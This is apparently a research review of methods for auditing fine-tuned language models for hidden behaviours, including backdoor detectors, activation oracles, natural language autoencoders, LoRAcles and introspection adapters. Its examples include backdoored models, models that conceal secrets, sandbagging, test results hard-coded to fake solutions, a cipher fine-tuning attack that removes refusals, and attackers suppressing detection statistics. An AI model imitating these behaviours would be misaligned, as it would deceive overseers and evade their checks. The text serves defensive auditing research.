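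Within the inverted-harmlessness group, the Frobenius norm of the weight changes tracked compliance better, with a rank correlation of about 0.99. Paul suggests using the classifier first to identify the type of change, then the norm to estimate its severity. However, the norm and compliance both rise with the length of training here, so the norm may only reflect the number of updates.

The steered adapters show that a behavioural test can also mislead. Llama Guard classified 99.4 percent of their answers as unsafe because it misclassified endless repetition as harmful content. Paul checked 300 answers with GPT-4o, a larger model, which classified none as harmful.

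### Screening adapters on model-sharing sites

A site that hosts thousands of adapters can't test each one on every phrase that might trigger a backdoor. Inspecting the files is much faster. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) built a detector that does this. It takes five numbers from each of four attention matrices in one layer: the Frobenius norm, the largest singular value, its share of the total, the entropy, and the *kurtosis* of the entries, which is high when a few entries are far larger than the rest. A logistic regression turns the 20 numbers into a score.

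The researchers fitted the detector to 400 harmless and 100 backdoored adapters for each of three model families and tested it on 50 of each kind per family. It made no errors. They expected a backdoor to leave a concentrated change in the weights because it links a simple trigger to a simple response, and in some cases they could read the response from the weights. The backdoors made the model output "HACKED". When the researchers translated the strongest output direction of one matrix into words, versions of "HACK" often appeared among the top 20 if at least 3 percent of the training examples contained the trigger, but rarely if only 1 percent did.

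The perfect score covers a narrow case. The test adapters had the same two triggers as the ones used for fitting, and they appear to change only one layer of the model, whereas Paul's change all 28. The test also included only 50 harmless adapters. Finding no false alarms among them is compatible with a true rate of nearly 6 percent, which would mean nearly 600 false alarms for every 10,000 harmless uploads to a site.

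Each model family also needed its own detector. The most informative feature differed between families, and for some features the direction of the difference could reverse. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, likewise reports that a weight statistic's AUC fell from 1.00 on one base model to 0.65 on a larger one, where the random seed caused more variation than the backdoor did. A site would therefore have to build a labelled collection for every popular base model. Closely related models might be able to share one, since Han and colleagues' classifier of image adapters lost almost no accuracy when they moved it from one version of an image generator to the next.

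### When running the model is unacceptable

For some adapters, avoiding legal risk is a more important reason to read the weights than speed. People use LoRA to adapt image generators to produce child sexual abuse material, and an auditor who tested such an adapter by generating images might commit a crime. In *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute looked for a way to screen these adapters without generating any images.

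They first checked whether the descriptions accompanying adapters would be enough. In a sample of 63,288 image adapters from a large hosting site, only 21 percent had detailed training records. Another 45 percent gave little more than the base model, the amount of training and one trigger word. The uploader controls all of this information and can falsify it.

The researchers could not train a detector on the material they wanted to find. They used a harmless stand-in, the apparent age of the people in an adapter's training pictures, and trained 300 adapters on synthetic faces of adults, youths and children. From each one they kept only the strongest output direction, u₁, of the relevant matrices. The reason for this choice is easiest to see in an adapter with one piece,

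ΔW = γwaᵀ,

where a is the cue that sets off the change, w is what the adapter then adds to the picture, and γ is its strength. Someone who picks another trigger word changes a, and someone who rescales the adapter changes γ, but w has to stay the same if the adapter is to produce the same subject. Here u₁ points along w.

A classifier using u₁ distinguished the three age groups with an AUC of 0.993. In a larger set of 957 adapters trained on seven kinds of subject, including birds, textures and aerial landscapes, the AUC was 0.98 with u₁ and 0.85 with Frobenius norms.

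This experiment has controls that Paul's lacks. Africa and colleagues randomly varied the rank, the learning rate (the size of each update) and the optimiser between adapters, then tried to predict these settings from u₁. The predictions were no better than chance, so the classifier can't have been using the settings to recognise the subject. All the faces came from one dataset, so differences between sources can't have affected the age test. The birds came from two sources. A detector trained and tested on both had an AUC of 0.96, but its AUC fell to 0.77 or 0.85, depending on the direction, when it was trained on one source and tested on the other. This drop shows that some of the signal was about the dataset, though much of it was about birds.

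A screening tool must also avoid flagging unrelated adapters. The age detector did not confidently classify any of 627 adapters on other subjects. When the researchers trained adapters on mixtures of adult and child faces, its score for "child" rose steadily with the share of child faces. They also hid the subject's age behind a trigger word in 60 adapters. The AUC on these was 0.83 overall, with 0.96 for children and a low of 0.68 for youths. The paper compares the 0.83 with a chance level of 0.33, but chance for an AUC is 0.5, so the result for youths is closer to chance than that comparison suggests.

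We don't yet know whether the detector would find adapters trained on child sexual abuse material. It recognises adapters trained on pictures of children, which have many legitimate uses, and does not test for sexual content. The paper says that success on harmless substitutes does not guarantee success on adapters that combine children and sexual content. The researchers also tested the detector only on adapters they had made themselves, each with a single subject. For now, a high score could help a site decide which adapters to refer for investigation first. This is a modest use, but no method that requires looking at the output could lawfully do the same.

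### Auditing without labelled adapters

All these classifiers need examples of what they are supposed to find. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, do without them. Their method, WeightWatch, assumes that the strongest output directions of a weight difference correspond to what the model newly learned. It has four steps:

1. Compute the weight difference for two matrices in each layer.
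2. Keep the 20 strongest output directions of each, or 40 per layer.
3. Run the tuned model on ordinary conversations and record the highest and lowest cosine between its activations and each direction.
4. Flag any new input that falls outside one of these ranges.

A direction that belongs to a backdoor should show little activity in ordinary use and increase sharply in activity when the trigger appears. The auditor doesn't need to know the trigger, or even that there is a backdoor.

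If n inputs come from the same source, the latest is equally likely to hold any rank among them, so on a given direction it has a 1/n chance of being the highest and a 1/n chance of being the lowest. With t directions, the false positive rate is therefore at most 2t/n. For 1,000 directions and 50,000 conversations, that limit is 4 percent. The measured rates were below 1 percent.

Zhong and Raghunathan tried the method on nine combinations of backdoor and training method. In eight, it flagged between 93 and 100 percent of the replies to prompts with the trigger. Those eight included models trained by reinforcement learning and models with changes to all their weights, so the method is less tied to one kind of training than Paul's classifier. In the ninth, it flagged 67 percent. The researchers attribute this to trigger words such as "2024", which also appear in ordinary conversations. But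 when they repeated the test with invented words, the figure rose only to 70 percent, so something else must also contribute. Results also varied for models trained to forget a topic. The method flagged 91 percent of questions about Harry Potter to a model trained to forget the books, but only 36 percent of questions about dangerous biology and hacking to a model trained to forget those subjects.

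The same directions can help an auditor find out what a model's fine-tuning was for. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three public chat models, OLMo, Qwen and Llama. For each direction, they gave GPT-5.1 the ten conversations with the highest cosines and the ten with the lowest, and asked for a description of at most ten words. In Qwen, 26 descriptions mentioned emojis, compared with one in OLMo and two in Llama. The researchers then gave all three models 50 prompts where an emoji would suit the reply. Qwen used emojis in 50 percent of its replies, OLMo in 26 percent and Llama in 6 percent. They had found Qwen's frequent emoji use through its weights, and as far as they knew, nobody had documented it before.

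Zhong and Raghunathan could also check the descriptions against OLMo's training data, which are public. The match was uneven. Prompts for the image generator Midjourney made up about 0.1 percent of the data and accounted for three directions, while political content made up between 1.7 and 3.7 percent and accounted for none. They argue that a model can train on data without changing much, and point out that OLMo remained poor at mathematics despite many mathematical examples. This is plausible, but it makes the method hard to prove wrong, because a missing topic could mean either that the training had no effect or that the method overlooked it.

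WeightWatch requires the base model's weights, and the units must be in the same order in both models, or the subtraction is meaningless. It also has to run the tuned model, so it can't be used on the image adapters that Africa and colleagues had in mind. As a monitor, it can catch a backdoor the first time someone triggers it, but an audit before release depends on which conversations are sampled. If none of them contains the trigger, the backdoor's direction will still be in the list, but the conversations used to describe it will be about something else.

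## The case for a separate model that answers questions about the audited one

A meta-classifier can only return labels from its training set, and an auditor rarely knows which labels to include. The firm with the delivered chatbot would have to suspect a brand preference before it could train a classifier to detect one.

An auditor can ask a language model "What was this model trained to do?" and get an answer about anything words can describe, not only the labels on a prepared list. This is the strongest reason for using a language model as the trusted tool. For example, an auditor would probably not have prepared a label for the cause of a problem in early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni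 and colleagues, 2026) examined these cases with a tool that turns activations into text. The text suggested that the model had taken the user for a native speaker of the other language. The researchers then found training examples in which the prompts had been translated into English but the answers were still in the original language.

Open answers can be wrong in many more ways than a label can, and someone has to judge whether they are right.

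### Questions about activations

*LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) introduced the task of answering open-ended questions about a model's activations. Researchers already used *probes*, small classifiers trained on activations, but Pan and colleagues argue that probes are limited in what they can capture because they output only a single number or token.

Training data is hard to find because nobody has a set of activations already labeled with their meaning in English. Pan and colleagues get around this by creating activations whose content they already know. They put an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, before a user's message and run the model on both. GPT writes questions and answers about the instruction. Pan and colleagues then insert the activations from the user's message into a copy of the model, the *decoder*, and train it to produce the written answers. The decoder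 never receives the text of the instruction, so it has to infer the instruction from the activations.

The method works for instructions similar to those in the training set. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists generalisation to other instructions among the method's technical challenges. An audit depends on this generalisation because a hidden objective may be unlike any instruction the researchers thought of.

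### How an activation oracle works

Karvonen and colleagues kept the basic design and trained on a much wider mix of tasks, hoping for a tool that could answer questions unlike any in its training. The audited model and the resulting activation oracle each get their own prompt:

1. The auditor runs the audited model on a prompt and records its activations at one layer, one list of numbers h for each token. They come from the *residual stream*, the running total to which every layer adds its results.
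2. The auditor writes a prompt for the oracle. It contains the layer number, a placeholder for each recorded activation, and a question in ordinary words.
3. The oracle processes this prompt as far as its second layer. There, each placeholder has an activation r of the oracle's own, and the auditor's program changes it to r′ = r + s·‖r‖·h/‖h‖.
4. The oracle runs its remaining layers on the changed activations and generates an answer.

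In the formula, ‖r‖ is the length of r, and s is a strength setting, normally 1. Suppose r = (3, 4), which has length 5, and h = (0, 50). Dividing h by its length gives (0, 1), so r′ = (3, 4) + 5 × (0, 1) = (3, 9). The result would be the same if h were (0, 2), so the oracle receives the direction of the audited model's activation but not its size. Pan and colleagues had overwritten r instead of adding to it. When Karvonen and colleagues tried overwriting r at the second layer, activations there grew 100,000-fold during training.

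The training set has about a million examples:

| Task | Examples | Source of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the words before or after a stretch of text from its activations | 600,000 | The text itself |
| Answer yes or no, for instance whether a review is positive | 336,000 | Seven existing labelled datasets |
| Answer questions about the model's instructions | 64,000 | Pan and colleagues' dataset |

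The prediction task needs no labels, so any body of text can supply more examples. Adding the task improved most results on one model even when the researchers kept the total at 400,000 examples, which suggests that variety helps as well as quantity.

All the activations come from the base model, so the oracle doesn't need a collection of labelled networks, which was the main burden of meta-classifiers. Training an oracle for an eight-billion-weight model took about ten hours on one graphics card.

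Activations mostly reflect the prompt, whereas an auditor wants to know about the fine-tuning. The auditor can therefore run the base model and the audited model on the same prompt and subtract:

d = h(audited) − h(base).

The difference d cancels out whatever the two models compute in the same way, and it goes into the oracle in place of h. The formula scales d to the length of r, however small d is. This can make a faint change readable, but the oracle then can't distinguish a large change from a negligible one.

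### Tests on models with something to hide

Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on four kinds of fine-tuned models. Some gave hints about a secret word without ever using it. Others assumed that the user was male or female but denied knowing the user's gender. A third set followed an encoded instruction in the prompt without revealing it. The last set gave bad advice about finance, medicine or extreme sports. They compared the oracles with the best earlier method that uses a model's internals.

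| What the auditor has to find | Activation oracle | Best earlier internal method |
|---|---|---|
| Secret word | 21% | 4% |
| User's gender | Almost always correct | Lower |
| Secret instruction | 59% | 52% |
| Subject of the fine-tuning | 2 out of 5 points | 2 out of 5 points |

The gender entry comes from Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech's *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026). They also repeated the secret-word test with four oracles, whose answers were correct between 17 and 65 percent of the time.

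These results are impressive for a tool that had never processed a fine-tuned model's activations. The earlier methods used pipelines tuned by hand for each task, while the oracle needed only one question. But on one of the three secret-keeping tasks, a method with no access to the model's internals did better than the oracle. That method makes the model continue the user's own message from an opening such as "The secret is".

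The first three tests also do little to support the argument about open questions, because their questions were narrow. The auditor asked for "the secret word", so they already knew there was one. For gender, the auditor told the oracle to answer only "Male" or "Female", which made it a classifier with two labels. When Torrielli and colleagues gave their oracles the 20 possible words to choose from, accuracy rose for all four and more than doubled in the best case, so an auditor with a list of suspicions should evidently use it.

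Only the fourth test used an open question. The researchers subtracted the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on a harmless request for a joke about a barista and a physicist, then asked the oracle to describe what was happening in the text. They gave ten of its answers to an investigator agent, which could also question both models before guessing what the fine-tuning was about. A score of 2 means that the agent identified the subject, such as finance, but noticed nothing wrong with the advice. Karvonen and colleagues doubt that a higher score was possible, since only one of the six models misbehaved noticeably outside its subject. However, hinting that the financial advice was odd would have earned a 3. The firm with the chatbot could not tell from "tuned on financial advice" whether the product was good or dangerous.

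An oracle may also just reconstruct the prompt from the activations and guess from that. To test this, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented biographies of 100 people, then prompted them with only a name. The prompt "My name is Maria Silva" doesn't contain her favourite food, so a correct answer has to come from what the model learned. Oracles for the three open models were right about 14 percent of the time, against about 5 percent for a base model without oracle training, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 percent. Oracles can therefore recover some learned facts. But asking the fine-tuned models directly gave the right answer more than 80 percent of the time, so an oracle is useful mainly when the audited model conceals something.

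In a real audit, the auditor has no known secret to use for tuning the settings, such as where in the audited model to take activations from. Torrielli and colleagues found that one oracle named the right word 41 percent of the time with activations from three-quarters of the way through the model, but only 6 percent with activations from halfway. Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracles often guess wrongly and give no sign of doubt.

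### Training a describer without known answers

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues object that researchers can train an oracle only on activations whose content they already know, such as an instruction they wrote themselves, so the oracle has to generalise to all others. Their *natural language autoencoder* doesn't need known answers. It checks a description by trying to rebuild the activation from the text, which should be possible if the description is good.

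The tool consists of two language models. The *verbaliser* takes an activation h and generates a description z. The *reconstructor* takes only z and produces an estimate ĥ of the original activation. Training reduces the average error

L = E‖h − ĥ‖².

The reconstructor learns from its errors in the ordinary way. The verbaliser outputs text, which can't be adjusted by tiny amounts, so it learns by reinforcement. It generates several descriptions of the same activation, and training favours those that make the reconstructor's error smaller.

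L can be low even if z is unreadable. The researchers therefore first train both models on summaries that Claude wrote of the text leading up to each activation, and later penalise the verbaliser for moving too far from this starting point. They measure the share of variance explained, 1 − L/L₀, where L₀ is the error from always guessing the average activation. Training on the summaries alone gives 0.3 to 0.4, and full training raises this to between 0.6 and 0.8.

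The researchers also tested whether the descriptions are related to what the model does. Claude was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to Claude's activations. In about half the attempts, Claude's rhyme changed to match the edit. This is reasonable evidence that the description reflected a plan, though some of the new endings were odd.

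The most relevant test for an auditor used a version of Anthropic's model that seeks high reward-model scores. Investigator agents with an autoencoder found the root cause of the model's behaviour more often than agents with other tools, and could do so without its training data.

A description can be good enough for the reconstructor to rebuild an activation and still be a poor explanation of it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes this objection in its title, and *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev that supports it. In that experiment, descriptions from a similar tool were enough to pick the right activation out of 1,000 in 95.7 percent of cases, but simple probes were better than the tool at classifying the same activations.

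*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports contrary evidence. The researchers asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. With almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, the model was more accurate when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the text itself. The descriptions must therefore have contained useful information that the model didn't state when asked directly.

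The details in an autoencoder's descriptions remain unreliable. Given a passage about a historical dynasty, it may name a king the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that such errors usually fit the passage's theme, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. They use the tool to generate hypotheses, which they then check by other means. For the Russian replies, they used the training data.

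### Questions about an adapter's weights

Neither an oracle nor an autoencoder can describe behaviour that the chosen prompts don't trigger. An adapter's weights don't depend on the prompt, so they avoid this problem.

*LoRAcles*, a paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, trains language models to answer questions about these weights. Its method resembles an activation oracle's, except that the inserted directions come from an adapter. *LoRAcle*, the published description of a version for a coding model with 30 billion weights, explains the conversion. The program takes seven kinds of matrix in each of the model's 48 layers and computes the singular value decomposition of each change. Most of these matrices take their input from the residual stream, and for them it keeps the input directions vᵢ. For those that write to the stream, it keeps the output directions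 uᵢ. Either way, the result is a list of 2,048 numbers, the width of the stream, so the language model can accept it as if it were an activation. The program keeps the 16 strongest directions per matrix, which makes

16 × 48 × 7 = 5,376

directions per adapter. Each goes into a placeholder by the same formula as in an activation oracle, and the auditor's question follows. As before, the formula removes lengths. The LoRAcle receives the directions in order of strength but not the strengths themselves, so this version can't use the overall size of the change, which tracked harmful compliance in Paul's experiment.

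To create the training data, the researchers briefly fine-tune each adapter on a handful of documents from the kind of text used to train language models, such as a page of advice on asthma. In the coding-model version, this took only 16 updates per adapter. Another language model writes questions and answers about the documents, and the LoRAcle learns to give those answers from the adapter's weights alone. Because the researchers know which documents went into each adapter, nobody has to label anything by hand, which makes very large collections practical. The paper reports that performance rose smoothly up to 100,000 adapters, though the method may need changes to scale further.

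This largely solves the problem of getting labels, but the labels describe what an adapter's training texts contained. A LoRAcle that learned only this would answer the least useful of the auditor's questions. The paper claims that the skill carries over to describing behaviour. It reports the best results so far on AuditBench and some success with subliminal learning, where the training data look harmless to a human reader. LoRAcles can also describe some behaviours of models fine-tuned without adapters, because a program can reduce any weight difference to its strongest directions.

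The paper describes LoRAcles as the first tool with more than trivial success at putting *semantic triggers* into words. These are conditions defined by meaning, such as any question about cooking, rather than by a particular string of characters. In *blessed_run_2*, the developer ceselder (2026) gives figures for one training checkpoint, which may differ from the version in the paper. The checkpoint gave four answers for each of 20 backdoors. At least one answer named the trigger for 60 percent of the backdoors, but only 30 percent of individual answers did. After a little more training, the share of backdoors with at least one correct answer fell from 60 to 35 percent. An auditor without the answer key could not tell from the four answers alone which, if any, was right, but could quickly test each one on the audited model, so even this hit rate could save a great deal of searching.

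According to the paper, LoRAcles are prone to hallucination and report only the most salient change, which limits their use beyond narrow fine-tuning. This is a serious weakness for the firm with the chatbot, because most of the contractor's training probably concerned refunds. A LoRAcle may correctly describe a polite refund assistant and leave out the preferred brand. Atkinson's meta-classifier had a similar problem with networks trained to recognise two classes.

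### Checking that the answers depend on the weights

A language model can produce a plausible description of an adapter without using the adapter. To test whether the coding-model version does this, its developers measured how well the LoRAcle predicted the correct answers for 181 adapters that were not in the training set when they inserted the right directions, another adapter's directions, or random numbers.

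| Inserted directions | Loss per token | Equivalent probability of each correct token |
|---|---|---|
| The adapter's own | 1.80 | 17% |
| Random numbers | 2.49 | 8% |
| Another adapter's | 2.68 | 7% |

The loss is the −log P penalty used in fine-tuning, averaged over tokens, and the last column converts it back to a probability with e^−loss. When random numbers replace the adapter's directions, the LoRAcle gives a generic answer. Another adapter's directions give worse results than random ones because they lead it to describe the wrong fine-tuning. This is good evidence that its answers depend on the weights, but it doesn't show that every detail is right. The LoRAcle usually recovers the subject and facts of the fine-tuning but may attach a fact to the wrong name. The 181 adapters were also of the same kind as those in training, so the test covers new documents but not hidden aims.

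The check matters because these tools can fail without any visible fault. In *loracle-olmo3-32b-v3 (injection gain α=2)*, ceselder reports that at the standard injection strength, s = 1, a LoRAcle for the model Olmo did equally well with the right adapter and the wrong one, which means it was ignoring the weights. Doubling the strength fixed this, with losses of 1.93 for the right adapter and 2.47 for the wrong one. In *Dynamic-rank LoRAcle (v2, rslora)*, ceselder reports that a version for Qwen had the same fault until a change in how the training adapters were scaled. The same source also warns that scoring answers against loosely worded descriptions of the hidden behaviours, instead of the official ones, inflates AuditBench results by a factor of 1.3 to 2.5.

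### Other ways to get answers from weights

An auditor who only wants to find a trigger word may not need a language model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) calculates a statistic for every token in the vocabulary from the weight difference and compares it with the same statistic in clean fine-tuned models. The token that stands out most, out of 49,152 or more, is often part of the trigger. The paper also shows that an attacker who knows the statistic can suppress it. Because the method looks for individual tokens, it has much less to detect when the trigger is something like "any question about cooking", and the case for LoRAcles is stronger for such triggers.

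General-purpose models can also inspect weights without being trained to. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra picked out a small language model trained on poisoned data in all ten runs. This case was easy because the poisoned model had been trained separately from the start and differed from the others in many ways. When the poison came from later fine-tuning, as is usual in an audit, Astra succeeded in seven runs. A smaller open model, Qwen3.8-27B, got only 8 of 21 right.

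Reading all of a large model's weights, rather than just a small adapter, is not yet feasible. *Weight Oracles* (2026) trains a language model to detect backdoors from the full weights of small networks and finds that the approach requires too much computation beyond a few million weights. The paper does not establish whether a language model detects backdoors better than a smaller detector would, and there is no obvious reason why it should for a yes-or-no question.

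### How separate the tool is

An activation oracle is not fully independent of the audited model. It is usually the same base model with a different adapter, so the two share all their other weights. Karvonen and colleagues loaded only one model during training, switching the oracle's adapter off to record activations and on to train it. LoRAcles are built the same way, and both halves of a natural language autoencoder start as copies of the model they describe.

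A direction in the residual stream has meaning only within a particular model, and a copy of that model can already use it. The coding-model LoRAcle can't interpret directions from any other base model.

The arrangement still protects the auditor from the contractor if the contractor changed only the adapter, because the oracle is trained without the suspect model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) finds that autoencoders made for an original model lose little reconstruction accuracy on lightly fine-tuned versions of it, so they don't have to be retrained on the suspect model either. However, if the base model is compromised, the oracle is compromised too.

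A tool built on an unrelated model would avoid this. Karvonen and colleagues cite two experiments in which language models learned to interpret the activations of a different model, so such a tool is possible. But in one of those experiments, models explained their own computations better than another model could, so an auditor may have to give up some accuracy for independence.

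## The case for training the audited model to describe itself

If a model can explain its own computations better than an outsider can, an auditor might not need the separate reader. A chatbot that steers customers to one brand must store the brand's name in its weights in a form it can put into words, because it names the brand in every recommendation. A LoRAcle has to learn to interpret thousands of directions before it can find that name, while the chatbot already uses it. If this argument is right, the auditor only needs a way to get the chatbot to state what it learned, and a light adapter may be enough.

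### Diff Interpretation Tuning

Goel and colleagues turned this argument into a method called Diff Interpretation Tuning, or DIT ("diff" is short for weight difference):

1. Choose many behaviours and fine-tune a copy of the base model M for each one. This gives the models M₁ … Mₙ.
2. For each model Mᵢ, write a question qᵢ about its fine-tuning and the correct answer yᵢ.
3. Train one more LoRA adapter, A, so that every Mᵢ gives its own correct answer when A is attached.

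The third step minimises

L(A) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | qᵢ; Mᵢ + A),

the usual fine-tuning penalty averaged over all the models. Only A changes during this training. In any one layer, the model computes with W₀ + Δᵢ + A, where W₀ is the base model's matrix and Δᵢ is the weight difference that produced the behaviour. All the models share the same A, and in these experiments they also get the same question. A therefore can't reduce the penalty by storing one answer. It has to make the answer depend on Δᵢ.

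For their main test, Goel and colleagues made 4,760 rank-1 adapters for each of several small models. Each adapter made the model bring up a particular topic, such as the NBA or Lady Gaga, but only if the message opened with a made-up "SEP code" starting with the right three digits. They trained A on 4,660 adapters and tested it on the other 100, which all had new topics. The question was "What topic were you trained on?", and a language model scored each answer from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (the same topic).

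| Method | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model directly | 1.21 | 1.12 |
| Ask 20 ordinary questions and let another model guess the topic | 1.38 | 1.55 |
| Ask the 20 questions with the secret code | 4.73 | 4.62 |
| DIT, without the code | 4.76 | 4.82 |

DIT did as well without the code as a questioner who knew it. A GPT-5.1 agent without the code did badly, even though it could send up to 100 messages to both the tuned Qwen model and its base model.

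The labelled collection was also cheap. Fine-tuning took about 29 seconds of computing per Qwen3-4B adapter and cost less than 80 dollars for all of them, not counting the cost of generating the training texts. A few hundred adapters would have been enough to reach most of the final score. The score on Qwen was 3.78 with 145 training adapters and 4.73 with 1,165, and it rose little after that.

A also worked with a kind of trigger that was not in its training set. When the researchers replaced the code with an invisible character at a random place in the message, the score was still 4.58. A worked on adapters of higher rank too. On models with changes to all their weights, the score stayed high for Gemma (4.58) but fell to 2.75 for Qwen.

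The method transferred much less well from one kind of behaviour to another. Goel and colleagues trained a second version on models that had each learned 100 news stories about one event, and this version recovered the headline well, with scores above 4. But on Qwen, the topic version scored 1.25 on the news models and the news version scored 1.22 on the topic models, hardly better than asking directly. An auditor would therefore have to know what kind of secret to look for, as with a meta-classifier, whose labels are fixed.

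DIT also failed to find triggers. When Goel and colleagues trained A to report the three secret digits instead of the topic, it got none of the 100 test cases right on any of five models. They compare the problem to a program that stores only a scrambled version of a password and prints "yes" when someone enters the right one. Anyone who reads the code can see that it prints "yes", but working out the password is hard. They admit this explanation is partly speculation. Without the trigger, an auditor who learns that a chatbot has a hidden interest in Lady Gaga can't easily reproduce the behaviour to confirm it.

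### Introspection adapters

Shenoy and colleagues tried to make the method work across different kinds of behaviour by using larger models, a more varied training set and a second stage of training. They consider the larger models the most important of these changes.

Their training set has 682 fine-tuned models in eight categories. Some models play down fire risks, some mention tidal pools in any context, and some add errors when asked to correct spelling. Two categories are closer to what the firm with the chatbot might face. In one, only 6 to 15 percent of a model's training examples show the behaviour and the rest are ordinary chat. In the other, most models have harmless quirks as well as a harmful behaviour. The researchers also tried to remove shortcuts. For example, for models that follow a simple rule, such as always choosing the cheapest house, they rewrote any training reply that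 stated the rule outright.

The first stage uses the same loss as DIT, with answers in the first person, such as "I downplay fire risks to cause harm". An adapter trained this way often reports behaviours that sound plausible but are not there. The second stage uses DPO to make such reports less likely:

1. Hold back a tenth of the behaviours from the first stage.
2. Attach the adapter to the models with those behaviours and collect its reports.
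3. Have a language model score each report from 1 to 10 against the true description.
4. Pair a report that scores at least 7 with one that scores at least two points lower. Add pairs that set the true description against a description of some unrelated behaviour.
5. Train the adapter to prefer the better report in each pair.

Suppose a model underperforms on purpose in number theory. The report "I sandbag on math problems" gets a 7, because it names the right kind of behaviour but is too broad. A report that would fit any chatbot, such as "I try to be helpful", gets a 3 or 4. For a better report y⁺ and a worse one y⁻, the DPO penalty is

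L = −log σ( β [ log (P(y⁺)/P₀(y⁺)) − log (P(y⁻)/P₀(y⁻)) ] ),

where P is the probability with the adapter in training, P₀ is the probability with the first-stage adapter, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), and β sets how strongly the penalty responds. The penalty falls when training raises the probability of the accurate report, relative to its starting point, by more than that of the inaccurate one.

This stage increased the share of correct reports in every comparison Shenoy and colleagues made. They think it works by making models less likely to report behaviours they don't have. However, their measure counts only how often a model describes the behaviour it does have, so it doesn't test this explanation directly.

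The adapters also became more effective as the models got larger. On new behaviours from familiar categories, the share of responses with a correct description rose from 37.7 percent for a Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights to 77.3 percent for one with 14 billion. Without an adapter, the share stayed below 10 percent at every size. This is encouraging for auditing large models, since many other ways of studying a network's internals become harder as the network grows.

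Variety in the training set also helped, up to a point. With the 14-billion-weight model, increasing the number of behaviour categories from one to seven raised the rate on new behaviours from those categories from 20.5 to 64.4 percent. On AuditBench, whose models differ more from the training set, the rate rose from 1.9 to only 10.0 percent with five categories and then levelled off. The number of behaviours within each category mattered less. An adapter for Llama 3.3 70B trained on 40 percent of the behaviours did nearly as well as one trained on all of them.

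### Tests on unfamiliar models

An auditor cares most about behaviours that nobody thought to put in the training set. One test of this used a known attack on companies that let customers fine-tune a model through an online service. The attacker first teaches the model a cipher with 20,000 harmless examples, then trains it on 317 harmful requests and answers, all in the cipher. The finished model refuses harmful requests in plain English but answers them in the cipher. Someone who reads the training data sees only harmless text and text they can't decipher.

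Shenoy and colleagues made nine Llama models this way, each with a different cipher. Their adapter's training set contained no encrypted text and no models that had learned to stop refusing. They attached the adapter to each model, asked it 100 general questions, and had Claude condense the answers into five guesses about the hidden behaviour. Across five runs per model, at least one guess was right in 57.8 percent of runs, and seven of the nine models had at least one successful run.

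This is a good result for an attack so unlike the training set, but the standard for success was generous. The reports described a model that no longer refuses, and never mentioned a cipher. In one list of guesses that counted as a success, the correct guess that the model complies uncritically with requests was listed below the claim that it plays down medical emergencies, a common false report from this adapter. The researchers also say they had no benign Llama models as controls, so it is hard to know how often a benign model would get the same guess.

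The open replication of Anthropic's reward-seeking model disclosed 16 of its 52 odd habits with the adapter, but only two without it. One of the 16 was a habit the model had picked up without direct training. Disclosing 16 habits is more than the adapter's training would suggest, since it had learned to report only one behaviour per model. However, the reports left out the aim behind the habits.

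A third test addressed flaws in the base model, which a method that subtracts the base model's weights can't find. Shenoy and colleagues took a model with a hidden behaviour and used it as the base for a new adapter, which they trained only on other behaviours. The two hidden behaviours they tested were giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and faking solutions to impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into the code. With the adapter, 8 and 10 percent of responses disclosed the behaviours, and without it none did. When the team added the same behaviours after training an adapter, the rates were 22 and 26 percent. The lower rates are still notable, because an adapter might easily have learned to treat anything common to all its training models as normal.

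### Why a small adapter is enough

An adapter might contain the skill of interpreting fine-tuned models, as a LoRAcle does, or it might only switch on an ability the model already has. Shenoy and colleagues favour the second view, and their best evidence is that much smaller adapters still work. On the 14-billion-weight Qwen model, their standard adapter changes every layer at rank 16. A rank-1 adapter in a single layer achieved 68.9 percent of its performance. They also tried adding a *bias vector*, a fixed list of numbers, to the activations at one layer. This raised the rate of correct reports to 2.38 times the rate without any adapter.

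A bias vector is the same for every audited model and every question, so the details of the behaviour must come from the fine-tuned model rather than from the vector. But if the starting rate was below 10 percent, as in the comparison of model sizes, a 2.38-fold increase means the vector brought out a correct report less than a quarter of the time. Some of the information is therefore easy to draw out, but reliable reports still need a larger adapter.

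The researchers also examined the activations of a model they had trained to add a warning about hazards and protective gear to every sentence. They used the *logit lens*, which converts the activations at a middle layer into the words they would produce if that layer were the last. Without an adapter, words related to the habit already appeared in the middle layers while the model answered a question about itself, but they faded before the final layer. With a one-layer adapter, they persisted to the final layer. This result fits the idea that the adapter amplifies existing information, though it covers only one habit in one model.

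In a 2026 forum study, experimenters pushed the activations of some of Shenoy and colleagues' published models in a direction associated with the role of a spy. Other researchers had derived this direction from role-play unrelated to self-description. The models then described their hidden behaviours about as often as they did with the introspection adapter, although the experimenters had expected the spy role to suppress such reports.

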